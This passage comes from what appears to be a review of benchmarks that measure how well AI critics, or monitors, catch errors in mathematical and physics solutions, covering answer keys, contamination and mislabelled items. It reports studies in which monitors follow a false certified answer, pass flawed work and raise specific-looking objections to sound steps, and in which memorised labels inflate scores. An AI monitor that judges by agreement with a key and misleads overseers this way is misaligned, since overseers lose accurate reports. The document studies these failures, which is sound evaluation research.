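Re-solving is less useful when a problem is open-ended, with no short answer to compare. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78.5% of its items are of this kind. The benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, relied on an earlier error or lacked sufficient justification.

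One solution claimed that an identity held in general but proved it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step because the equality might fail for other inputs. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. To catch the error, a critic had to notice that the written argument didn't prove the general claim, which it could miss even if it knew how to solve the problem.

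Many models that looked competent on ProcessBench did badly on Pandit and colleagues' benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B's balanced F1 for finding the first error fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Weak critics mostly failed by approving nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues observe that critics rank roughly in order of mathematical ability, and suggest that a critic may need a minimum level of solving skill. That is plausible, but they don't give solving scores for most of the 29 models, so readers can't check how closely the two rankings match.

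For the three models that wrote the solutions, the team did compare the two abilities. Each model judged its own work, and the comparison used two rates for each solution:

solve rate = steps the annotators marked correct / all steps

verification rate = steps on which the model and the annotators agreed / all steps

The verification rate was higher for all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that critics may not need to be as capable as the models they check.

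The rates don't support this conclusion well. A model that marked every step correct would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps they had marked correct, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. To do better, it only has to catch more bad steps than it wrongly rejects good ones. If a is the share of correct steps it accepts and b the share of wrong steps it catches, then

verification rate = solve rate × a + (1 − solve rate) × b

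Across the benchmark, 58% of steps are correct, which is the solve rate. A critic that accepts 95% of correct steps therefore needs to catch only 7% of the wrong ones for its verification rate to exceed the solve rate. On a solution where most steps are wrong, even random labels would beat the solve rate on average.

The solve rate also overstates the solver's ability. Over half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions (6%) were correct throughout, as a proof must be. There is no natural scale for comparing that percentage with verdict accuracy, because guessing gets a verdict right half the time but almost never produces a proof.

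Even a fair comparison of score levels would not show whether verification and problem solving are distinct abilities. Every student in a class might score 20 points higher in French than in German, and the two exams could still rank the students in the same order. Evidence for a distinct ability would be that some models verify better than their solving ability predicts. Here GPT-5 ranked first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Claude Sonnet 4 third on both abilities, but two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

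### Testing for a separate critique factor

Psychologists deal with this problem by giving several tests of each ability and looking for the hidden abilities, or factors, that best explain the pattern of scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, applies the method to language models. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

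where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f its levels of the hidden abilities, and e the error specific to each benchmark. L contains the loadings, which show how strongly each score depends on each ability. For a critique factor to have discriminant validity, critique tests should load on it more heavily than solving tests do.

Suppose researchers have three solving tests and three critique tests, each with a loading of 0.9 on its own ability and zero on the other. Two tests of the same ability should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A solving test and a critique test should correlate at 0.81 times the correlation between the two abilities. If the abilities correlate at 1, all six tests correlate at 0.81 and a single factor explains all the correlations. If the abilities correlate at 0.7, the correlations between solving and critique tests drop to 0.57, and two factors fit the data better.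 Using several tests of each ability solves the reliability problem in Lin's results, because the model can separate each test's noise into an error term.

Factor analysis needs many models. Kearns describes an earlier team's analysis of 29 models that fitted poorly, which the team attributed to the small sample. He used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard of open models, with scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. If many of these models are near-copies, the sample provides less evidence than its size suggests. Another team he discusses cut 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

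Model size also complicates the question, because larger models tend to do better at everything. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variation. His own version, which lets size influence the abilities and allows scores to level off near the guessing rate and near 100%, produced two large factors, explaining 41% and 36%.

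He concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But he got almost the same split (41% and 37%) when he allowed for the levelling off and left size out, so the split seems to have come from how he treated guessing and ceilings. This would matter for critique too, because guessing succeeds far more often on a verdict test than on an open mathematics problem. An analysis that ignored this could find a "critique factor" that reflected only the different scales.

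Kearns's data contain no critique benchmark, and none of the critique studies above fitted a model of this kind. The closest task in his data, on formal fallacies, loaded on the same factor as logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. One task is too little evidence to establish or rule out a critique factor.

A proper test would give a large and varied set of models several solving tests and several critique tests, preferably built on the same problems. It should include models trained specifically as critics, since abilities that rise together in general-purpose models may stop doing so under specialised training. The critique tests should also use different scoring methods. If all of them scored verdicts with F1, models that objected readily would do well on every one, and researchers could mistake this readiness to object for skill in criticism.

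## Dependence on answer keys

Most critique benchmarks rely on an answer key, a set of reference answers to their questions. Designers compare each solution's final answer with the key to label the solution correct or incorrect. Some also show the key to the critic, or to the person or model that grades the critique. Each use can introduce its own error, as a variant of the coin problem shows.

Suppose the task is to find the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three coin flips. A solution treats zero, one, two and three heads as four equally likely cases. Two of them have fewer than two heads, so the solution gives the probability as 2/4 = 1/2. The answer is right, but the four cases are not equally likely.

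| Use of the key | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Labelling the solution | The label is "correct", so a critic that objects to the false claim loses a point |
| Informing the critic | The critic sees that 1/2 matches the key and approves the solution without checking the steps |
| Informing the grader | The grader sees that 1/2 matches the key and marks down a critique that objects |

### How often right answers hide flawed reasoning

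ProcessBench gives the best estimate of how often the first problem arises. Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and their annotators checked the steps in both groups. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the verdict accuracy that a perfect critic, one that judged every solution as the annotators did, would get when scored against the key.

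| Problem set | Right answers with a flawed step | Share | Perfect critic's score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 98% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 74% |

If the labels came from the answer key, a critic that compared only final answers with the key, without reading the reasoning, would score 100% on all four sets. This hardly matters for school mathematics, but on Olympiad problems such a benchmark would rank that critic far above one that judged every solution correctly.

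The solutions came from Qwen and LLaMA models that are now old, but the share rose with difficulty for every model. The share also depends on what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts missing justifications, which are probably more common in solutions to hard problems. Yeadon and colleagues used a narrower definition and found an error in 24 of 154 right-answer solutions (16%) by much newer models to very hard physics questions. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of those 24. A designer therefore has to decide which flaws a critic should report before working out how many of a key's labels are wrong.

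Developers also use keys to label individual steps as cheap training data for models that score steps. In the Math-Shepherd method, a step's label depends on how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. A false step can therefore get a good label if later steps tend to correct it. A Math-Shepherd model averaged 31.5 on ProcessBench, while a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels averaged 56.5. The two models used different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

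### Showing the critic the answer

Yeadon and colleagues ran the most direct test of how critics use an answer key. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark on which current models still fail many questions. The models wrote their 237 solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers planted no errors. Of these solutions, 130 had no errors, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but contained a false step. The team calls these 24 the critical set, because checking the final answer would not catch the error.

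Eight critics, which the paper calls monitors, judged whether each solution contained an error and named the first false step. They ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak model, to Anthropic's Fable 5. The team varied what the critics knew about the answer.

| Condition | What the critic had besides the question and solution | Balanced accuracy | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | 0.637 | 26.1% |
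| Hint | The right answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified | The right answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Revise | Its own blind verdict, then the certified answer | 0.783 | 41.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions the critic flags and the share of clean solutions it passes. Guessing scores 0.5.

From the averages alone, a reader might conclude that the certified answer made the critics much better at checking physics. But a program that flagged a solution only when its final answer differed from the key would have done better still. It would catch all 83 wrong answers, miss the whole critical set and raise no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of

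(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888

The program can't locate a single error, yet it scored higher than both the average certified critic and Fable 5, the best of the eight, which scored 0.844 without the answer.

The critics' improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where the certified answer raised recall (the share of flawed solutions that the critics flagged) by 0.299. On the critical set, recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), so there was no evidence of a gain, even though the prompt warned critics that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. For all eight critics, the change in recall was higher on solutions with wrong answers than on the critical set.

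When given the certified answer, weak critics also flagged wrong answers almost as often as strong ones did. Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of them and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%, although their blind balanced accuracies were 0.528 and 0.844. A benchmark that gave critics the key and consisted mainly of wrong answers would barely separate a critic near chance from the best one in the study.

The team tested whether having the answer left the critics' ability to check reasoning intact and only made them more willing to pass solutions with right answers. On the 154 right-answer solutions, the critics' balanced accuracy in telling flawed solutions from clean ones was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it. With the answer, they passed more clean solutions but also missed more flawed ones, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

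The revise condition had a similar result. After learning the right answer, critics flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the critical solutions they had previously passed. They also withdrew some correct objections.

### Swapping the answer

These comparisons involve different solutions, and errors in the critical set might be harder to spot. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. The experiment included seven of the eight critics.

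In one version, the team took 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's wrong answer to the critics as the certified one. The critics' rate of flagging these solutions was 0.659 lower than when they had the true answer (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711) and 0.389 lower than when they had no answer.

In the other version, for each of 50 clean solutions, the team certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580 (0.451 to 0.699).

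A critic that judged only the reasoning would have given the same verdicts each time, because the reasoning had not changed. The size of the swings shows that the critics' verdicts depended heavily on whether the solution agreed with the supposed key. The critics still flagged some solutions whose wrong answer matched the false key, so they were at least partly reading the solutions.

The critiques also changed. In 177 cases, a critic had named the exact first error without an answer key. Critics passed only 2 of those solutions when given the true answer, but 98 (55%) when given a false answer that matched the solution's. When the false answer conflicted with a correct solution, 83% of the new objections blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. An overseer reading one of those critiques would see a specific objection to a sound step, with no sign that it came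 from a mismatch with the key.

Stronger critics also missed more wrong answers when given a false key. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer solutions with no key, but 26.8% with a false key that matched the wrong answer. Fable 5's rate fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

Yeadon and colleagues concede that relying on a trustworthy key is "not necessarily irrational". In their data, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with right answers did, so a critic that learns the answer is right has good reason to think an error less likely. This is a fair defence of the critics but not of the benchmark, because people need oversight most where no trusted answer exists. The blind score of 0.637 is a better guide to those cases than the certified score of 0.796.

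The evidence about the critical set is much weaker than the evidence from the swaps. The set has only 24 solutions, and the interval ranges from a small gain to a substantial loss. The lead author settled the label for 16 of them. The people and models that produced the labels also had access to the right answer, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions that reached it.

Most of the 24 errors were also minor. Eight were in abandoned lines of reasoning or were corrected later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't change the answer. One of the two serious errors came in a question about whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude would fall and answered "down". The answer was right, but the correct reason is that the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.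 Two cases are too few to show how well critics catch arguments that fail completely but reach the right answer.

The main swap result avoids most of these problems, because it only requires knowing which final answers are wrong. The physicists and the language models that labelled the solutions agreed on that 95.6% of the time.

### When the grader has the key

A model that grades free-text work often receives a reference answer too. Yeadon and colleagues report that, in their earlier study, a deliberately false reference solution led models to mark correct physics work as wrong. A correct reference can also make a model too generous. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model and human graders on students' mathematics, describes a solution that reached the right area but skipped much of the work that the marking scheme required. Gemini inferred the missing algebra from the correct result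 and awarded full marks, while the human grader marked only what the student had written. A model that grades this way could also give full marks to a critique that reaches the right verdict but omits much of the reasoning.

Marking schemes create a similar risk. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its proof grader sometimes gave too much credit to solutions whose structure closely mirrored the marking scheme. Overall, though, the grader was too harsh by more than a point about as often (12.2% of cases) as it was too generous (10.8%).

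Other graders don't reliably follow the answer key when it is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how thirteen models graded answers to factual questions when the reference answer was replaced with a false one. The models' task was to follow the reference, so they should have accepted answers that matched it even though it was false. On a set of science questions, with false references taken at random from other questions with the same type of answer, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-4o may have been rejecting nearly every answer, since rejecting all of them would have scored 50%, whereas ignoring the reference and grading by the facts would have scored 0%.

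The physics critics followed false keys, but many of these graders did not, most likely because they knew the correct answers. When Lee and colleagues used a grader's own mistaken answer as the false reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. They also found smaller losses with plausible false answers than with random ones, and the false answers in the physics experiment were plausible enough for a leading model to have produced them. A key therefore seems to influence graders most when they know least about the question, which is also when designers most want to provide one.

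Human graders face the same difficulty. ProcessBench's annotators were not supposed to need the reference solutions, but they hesitated so much over hard problems that Zheng and colleagues provided the solutions, while still telling the annotators to check every step. If people respond to a matching answer even partly as the critics did, the 51.8% figure for Omni-MATH is an underestimate.

References can still help graders. As described earlier, GPT-4's ratings of critiques agreed much better with experts' ratings when it had a reference critique. But designers can run the swap test on a grader as easily as on a critic. If the grade for an unchanged critique depends on which answer the grader treats as correct, the score partly measures agreement with the key.

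### What keys exclude

A benchmark that needs an answer key can include only questions with a definite answer that somebody already knows. A question written to have one definite answer may turn out to have more than one. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because its reference answer assumed a limit of 10⁷ load cycles, although 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A model that chose 10⁶ would have been marked wrong for an answer many engineers accept.

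Much of the work people want AI systems to do is like the fatigue question or has even less of a fixed answer. An essay can be good in many ways. A plan to move a hospital's patient records to a new system has no answer key, and the most useful criticism might be that the plan has no fallback if the transfer fails halfway. New research has no key because nobody knows the answer before the work is done, and it may remain uncertain afterwards.

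Benchmarks with answer keys have limited content validity because they cover only a small part of the work that overseers would have to judge. They also mostly test for one kind of flaw, a false step on the way to a definite result. Critics of plans and essays more often need to notice that something is missing or that the author has answered the wrong question. A high score on keyed problems is little evidence that a critic can find such flaws.

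Step-by-step labels from experts, like those in Pandit and colleagues' olympiad benchmark, let critique benchmarks include proofs, but the experts must still be able to follow the whole solution.

### Benchmarks without keys

One way to do without a key is to compare a critique with other people's critiques. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do this for reviews of scientific papers. They measure how much easier a human review becomes to predict once a language model has read the review under test:

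score = log P(human review | model's review) − log P(human review)

A second version also takes the paper's abstract into account, so a review earns little by repeating it. Padding reviews with the same meaningless sentences raised GPT-4o's ratings but not these scores. However, a review earns nothing for identifying a serious flaw unrelated to anything in the human review.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related approach, peer prediction, which rewards answers that help predict what others report. Larger models scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy across subject areas. These results are encouraging, but measuring accuracy required an answer key.

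*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious method for when people can no longer write or check the hardest questions. An answer counts as correct if no critic can convince a judge that it contains a specific error. A person who can't verify a fifty-page proof may still be able to verify that a counterexample refutes one of its lemmas.

The procedure works as follows.

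1. A model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. The other models try to find fault with both. If any objection holds up, the question is dropped.
3. Another model answers the question, and the model that wrote it either accepts the answer or names an error.
4. The two can debate the alleged error for up to five turns each, and a panel of other models decides whether it is real. If the panel disagrees, people decide.

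This procedure handles one of the problems with verdicts well. If an answer is wrong but the critic names the wrong error, the judges are supposed to reject the objection, so the misdirected critique of the coin problem would fail. However, the faulty answer then counts as a success. A critic can also win with a mixture of true and false objections, so the procedure does little to discourage false accusations.

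Marro and colleagues tested eight models on questions from 44 fields of mathematics and based the final scores on 1,897 answers. Their ranking of the models as answerers had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three recent mathematics contests. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because four of the models scored above 80% in every contest and the other four below 30%. A method that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each at random would average a correlation of about 0.76.

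The rankings also barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges. But these judges made the final decision on only 61 claims, so replacing them could hardly have affected the rankings much.

A better test looked for errors that the critics had missed. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers to the same question that had survived critique and judged 4.23% of the pairs (160 of 3,779) to be incompatible, which means that at least one answer in each pair was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. They may be right, but the test would miss a mistake that two leading models share, or two flawed proofs of a true theorem, because the answers would be compatible.

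For measuring critique, the main limitation is in the scoring model:

P(answer survives) = σ(b − a − d)

Here b is the strength of the model that answers, a is the strength of the model that wrote the question and criticises the answer, d is the extra difficulty of the question, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed an error. The outcomes don't distinguish between these explanations, so Marro and colleagues use a to measure both question writing and error finding. A poor critic could therefore have a high value of a if it writes very hard questions.

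The critic has also worked out its own answer in advance, and that answer has survived everyone else's objections. The critic can use it almost like an answer key, comparing it with the answer under review and looking for an error where they differ. Withholding the official key does not prevent this. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question first and use their own answer as the reference. The judges became better at spotting wrong answers when their own was right, but worse overall when it was wrong.

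Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires errors that someone can demonstrate from a short excerpt. Such errors are common in mathematics and programming. The missing fallback in the hospital plan is harder to demonstrate, because two sensible people could disagree about whether the plan needs one. The method removes the need for a known answer, which matters for research mathematics, but it does not extend to most essays and plans.

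### The case for keeping keys

Answer keys have an advantage that is hard to replace, because every other label in this section depends on the opinion of a person or model that has read the solution. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right, more often than they agreed on whether the solution contained an error or where it was. Defenders of keys can reasonably argue that a precise label for the final answer is more valuable than a disputed one for the reasoning.

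An answer key still involves some opinion, because somebody wrote it and may have been wrong. Matching a solution to the key can also take judgement, as when the solution gives 0.18 and the key has 0.175. But the key's answer is fixed before anyone writes the solution or the critique, so a persuasive critic can't change it, whereas one could sway a model or a person who grades critiques by reading them.

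This defence supports using keys to label solutions, but not showing them to critics. It also supports labels for wrong answers more than labels for right ones. If the key is right, a solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, and ProcessBench's annotators found one in more than 99% of the solutions whose answers didn't match. A matching answer is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, especially on hard problems. Designers who only need to know whether a solution contains an error could therefore use the key to label solutions with wrong answers and have experts read the rest. In the physics study, that would have meant reading 154 solutions instead of 237.

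## Memorised problems and mislabelled items

Withholding the answer key from a critic achieves little if the critic learned the key in training. Most critique benchmarks take their problems from public problem sets, and language models train on vast amounts of web text, so test items can easily get into the training data (contamination). Audits of public problem sets have also found wrong reference answers, and a critic that memorised one of these gets credit for repeating it.

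### Which benchmarks reuse public problems

A model that has seen GSM8K has seen problems from at least four critique benchmarks: the one by Luo and colleagues, *RealCritic*, ProcessBench by Zheng and colleagues, and MathCheck, which plants errors in solutions to GSM8K problems. *RealCritic* and ProcessBench also draw on MATH and OlympiadBench.

PRM800K, a set of human judgements on solution steps, uses problems from the MATH dataset, and the benchmark PRMBench reuses PRM800K. Pandit and colleagues are an exception because they chose problems from very recent olympiads.

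Most of these benchmarks paired existing problems with new solutions and labels, so a critic could have seen those solutions and labels only if its training data included the benchmark itself.

### What a critic can remember

The simplest thing for a critic to memorise about a problem is its answer. A critic that has done so can compare that answer with the solution's final answer, like a critic that re-solves the problem and never makes a mistake.

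A critic may also remember the published solution. Suppose the published solution to the ProcessBench problem about cos 568° reduces the angle to 208° and then uses cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°. The solution under review has cos(−28°) instead of cos 152°. A critic could name the faulty step by noticing this difference, without knowing why the identity is false. It might also reject a valid solution that used a different method.

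Third, the critic may remember the benchmark's own error labels. A model that memorised the ProcessBench record for the cosine problem could reply "2" and get full marks. Training sets can cause the same problem. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excluded models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because the two datasets overlap.

| What the critic remembers | Scores it can inflate | What memory doesn't provide |
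|---|---|---|
| The answer | Verdict, correction | The location or explanation of the error |
| The published solution | Verdict, correction, often location | A way to judge a different valid method |
| The error labels | Verdict, location | An explanation or correction |

### Evidence of contamination

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of contamination for ProcessBench or similar benchmarks. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which combines several models' judgements of a solution, warns that strong ProcessBench scores may partly reflect memorised solutions, but does not test this.

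The closest measurement of contamination is for *RewardBench* (2024), which tests whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found 5,402 contaminated prompts in their training data, and 445 after cleaning it. Their models scored higher on RewardBench when retrained on the cleaned data. Overlap alone doesn't show that a score is inflated, because a shared prompt may come with different answers or a different preference.

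Much more evidence of memorisation comes from benchmarks that test solving. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On newly released problems from LiveMathBench, the Qwen model's rates fell to 0% and 2%.

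This makes critique scores for Qwen models on MATH problems suspect, but memorising problems doesn't automatically make a model a good critic. The general Qwen2.5-7B completed only 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems, yet in tests by Yang and colleagues, the general 7B model found first errors better than the mathematics model did.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a stricter test. It gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out test items that were not in its prompt, along with their reference answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, two of the three sources for Luo's benchmark.

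When the study counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21. This drop greatly overstates the effect of memorisation. Only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so ERNIE must have solved about 86% of those (17.21 / 19.9), compared with about 92% of the leaked items. The six-point difference is a better estimate of the inflation, though the two groups may differ in difficulty and the leak test may have missed some items.

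Memorisation had a clearer effect in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes a reported software bug and tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the original fixes and could have given hints, but a separate model checked the strongest cases for such hints.

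GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A critic with the same memory could seem perceptive by objecting that a fix lacked `edit_only`.

Contamination may inflate scores most on hard items. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks it classed as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten entries. Every entry lost more than 20% of its score on tasks rated at one to four hours, but less than 10% on tasks rated at under an hour. The larger drop may also have occurred because the remaining long tasks were harder than the ones removed.

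The evidence on whether models have memorised Olympiad problems is mixed. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that Omni-MATH's own contamination analysis reported very few contaminated problems. This is somewhat reassuring for the hardest part of ProcessBench, at least for models from that time.

### Tests for contamination and what they miss

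The most direct remedy for memorisation is to use fresh problems, but models may score lower on them for other reasons. Memorisation could explain some of Llama-3.3-70B's steep drop from ProcessBench to Pandit's benchmark, but the solutions in Pandit's set are also longer. *Reasoning Jury* found that their median length is about that of the longest Olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. The newer solutions also came from stronger models, so the errors in them may be harder to spot.

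A fair comparison would use old and new problems of similar difficulty, with solutions by the same models and labels by the same annotators. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported similar results for its step-checking model on MATH and on problems the model could not have seen. This is good evidence that contamination didn't cause that result, but it is weak evidence about later models.

Wu and colleagues avoided memorisation by generating random arithmetic expressions. A designer could do the same for critique by generating solutions that each contain a known error, but the test would cover only calculation. Fresh problems from other sources lose their value once people publish them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that detection methods cannot certify that a benchmark will stay clean.

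Another test changes the numbers in an old problem. With four coin flips instead of three, the probability of fewer than two heads is (1 + 4) / 16 = 5/16. A critic that relied on remembering 1/2, the answer for three flips, would reject a correct solution. But a critic that remembered the published method could still apply it to the new numbers. The test can also fail to detect memorisation in models that trained on similar variants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that some models have trained on problems with the same words and different numbers.

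Researchers can also compare items from before and after a model's training cutoff. When given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and none of the 30 from 2025. The difference is consistent with memorisation, but the size of the effect is hard to measure with so few problems, and developers don't always disclose what their models were trained on or when.

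Critique benchmarks have several cutoff dates because their problems, answers and labels can be published at different times. The MATH problems and answers were public well before the ProcessBench labels, which appeared in 2024. A model whose training ended between those dates could have memorised the answers but not the labels.

Tests that look for recited text can also miss memorisation. None of the four models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* wrote out a complete MATH-500 item, but they might still have recognised the problems or recalled the answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried ten detection methods and found that reinforcement learning, which many current critics have undergone, can conceal earlier contamination from these methods.

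A simple test for memorised error labels would be to add a harmless first step, such as a restatement of the problem, to every ProcessBench solution. The correct label for the cosine solution would change from 2 to 3, but a critic that had memorised the original label would still answer 2. Hiding the solution and treating every correct step number as a sign of memorisation would be a mistake, because Zheng and colleagues found that errors cluster in the early steps, which makes blind guessing easier.

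### How wrong labels arise

A wrong reference answer usually causes a correct solution to be marked incorrect. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. They corrected the answers for 14 of the 79 questions they used.

Without the corrections, 42 solutions, three for each of those 14 questions, would have been compared with a faulty key. About 65% of solutions in the study had the right answer. If that rate held for these questions, around 27 correct solutions would have counted as wrong, or 11% of the 237.

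Tests can also pass a faulty computer program. In one example from Luo's benchmark, a function should check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, but it returns True if the difference is less than *or equal to* the threshold. It therefore wrongly returns True for 1.0 and 1.5 with a threshold of 0.5. The benchmark labels the function correct, so a critic that identified the error would lose a point.

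Luo and colleagues tried to remove questions with wrong reference answers. For GSM8K, they kept a question only if the reference answer was between about 0.35 and 1.4 times as common as the most common wrong answer. If the reference answer is plainly wrong, few models give it, so the question is usually removed. But if a question has two reasonable readings, the answers could split evenly between them and the question would be kept. The benchmark would then label solutions as "incorrect" for following the reading that the reference answer doesn't use.

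*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) presents a way to find flawed questions in nine benchmarks. The method flags a question if, for example, models that do well overall tend to get it wrong. Experts then review the flagged questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed flaws in 84% of them.

The paper says that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, but 88 of 997 (8.8%) were counted as invalid in its own experiment. These figures include ambiguous wording and faulty grading as well as wrong answers.

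The same method could flag some of a critique benchmark's best items. Suppose most high-scoring critics re-solve the problems. They will tend to approve a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, while a weaker solver that reads the steps may reject it. If the item is correctly labelled "flawed", it will look suspicious because the top critics get it wrong. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics can mislead when a benchmark measures several abilities, so expert review is essential here.

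### What wrong labels do to the maximum score

If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a critic whose true accuracy is a will have

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The second term accounts for mislabelled items that the critic also misjudges, so that its answer matches the label by accident. The table shows the expected results on 1,000 items with 5% of the labels wrong.

| Critic | Matches among 950 right labels | Matches among 50 wrong labels | Score |
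|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Judge with 80% accuracy | 760 | 10 | 77.0% |
| The same judge, after memorising 80% of the labels | 912 | 42 | 95.4% |
| Critic that memorised every label | 950 | 50 | 100% |

The third critic outscores the perfect judge, although it would still misjudge one new solution in five. It has to memorise more than about 78% of the labels to do this.

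Without memorisation, random label errors distort the comparison less. The true gap of 20 points between the first two critics shrinks to 18, but their order stays the same. Errors that affect some models more than others can change the order, and a few invalid questions can be enough when most models score close to the maximum. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the invalid questions were revised and second from the top afterwards.

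OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. If no model could pass those tasks fairly and all the others were sound, the maximum fair score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement.

Known label errors can help detect memorisation. The judge with 80% accuracy should match about 20% of the wrong labels, but after memorisation it matches 84%. Designers who correct a benchmark could keep the old labels and check how often new critics match the wrong ones. A high match rate would be strong evidence of memorisation, unless the critic and the labeller had made the same mistakes independently.

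Replacing an old benchmark with a newer one can reduce contamination without fixing the label problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because its models showed much less sign of having memorised it. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

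## Whether test errors resemble the errors that matter in oversight

A critique benchmark with fresh problems and perfect labels would still measure only how well a critic catches the errors in that benchmark. Critics catch some types of error more often than others, so the score depends on the mix:

share of errors caught = sum over error types of (type's share of all errors × critic's catch rate for that type)

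Suppose a critic catches 95% of calculation slips but only 20% of missing cases, where an argument overlooks a situation it should cover. If 90% of a benchmark's errors are slips and the rest are missing cases, the critic catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% of them. In work where the two types are equally common, the same critic catches 57.5% of the errors.

A critique benchmark's content validity depends on how closely the errors in the test match those an overseer needs help with.

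| Dimension | Typical of critique benchmarks | What an overseer may face |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Planted errors, or models' natural errors on exam-style problems | Natural errors in real work |
| Extent | One faulty step | A conflict between distant parts of a long piece of work |
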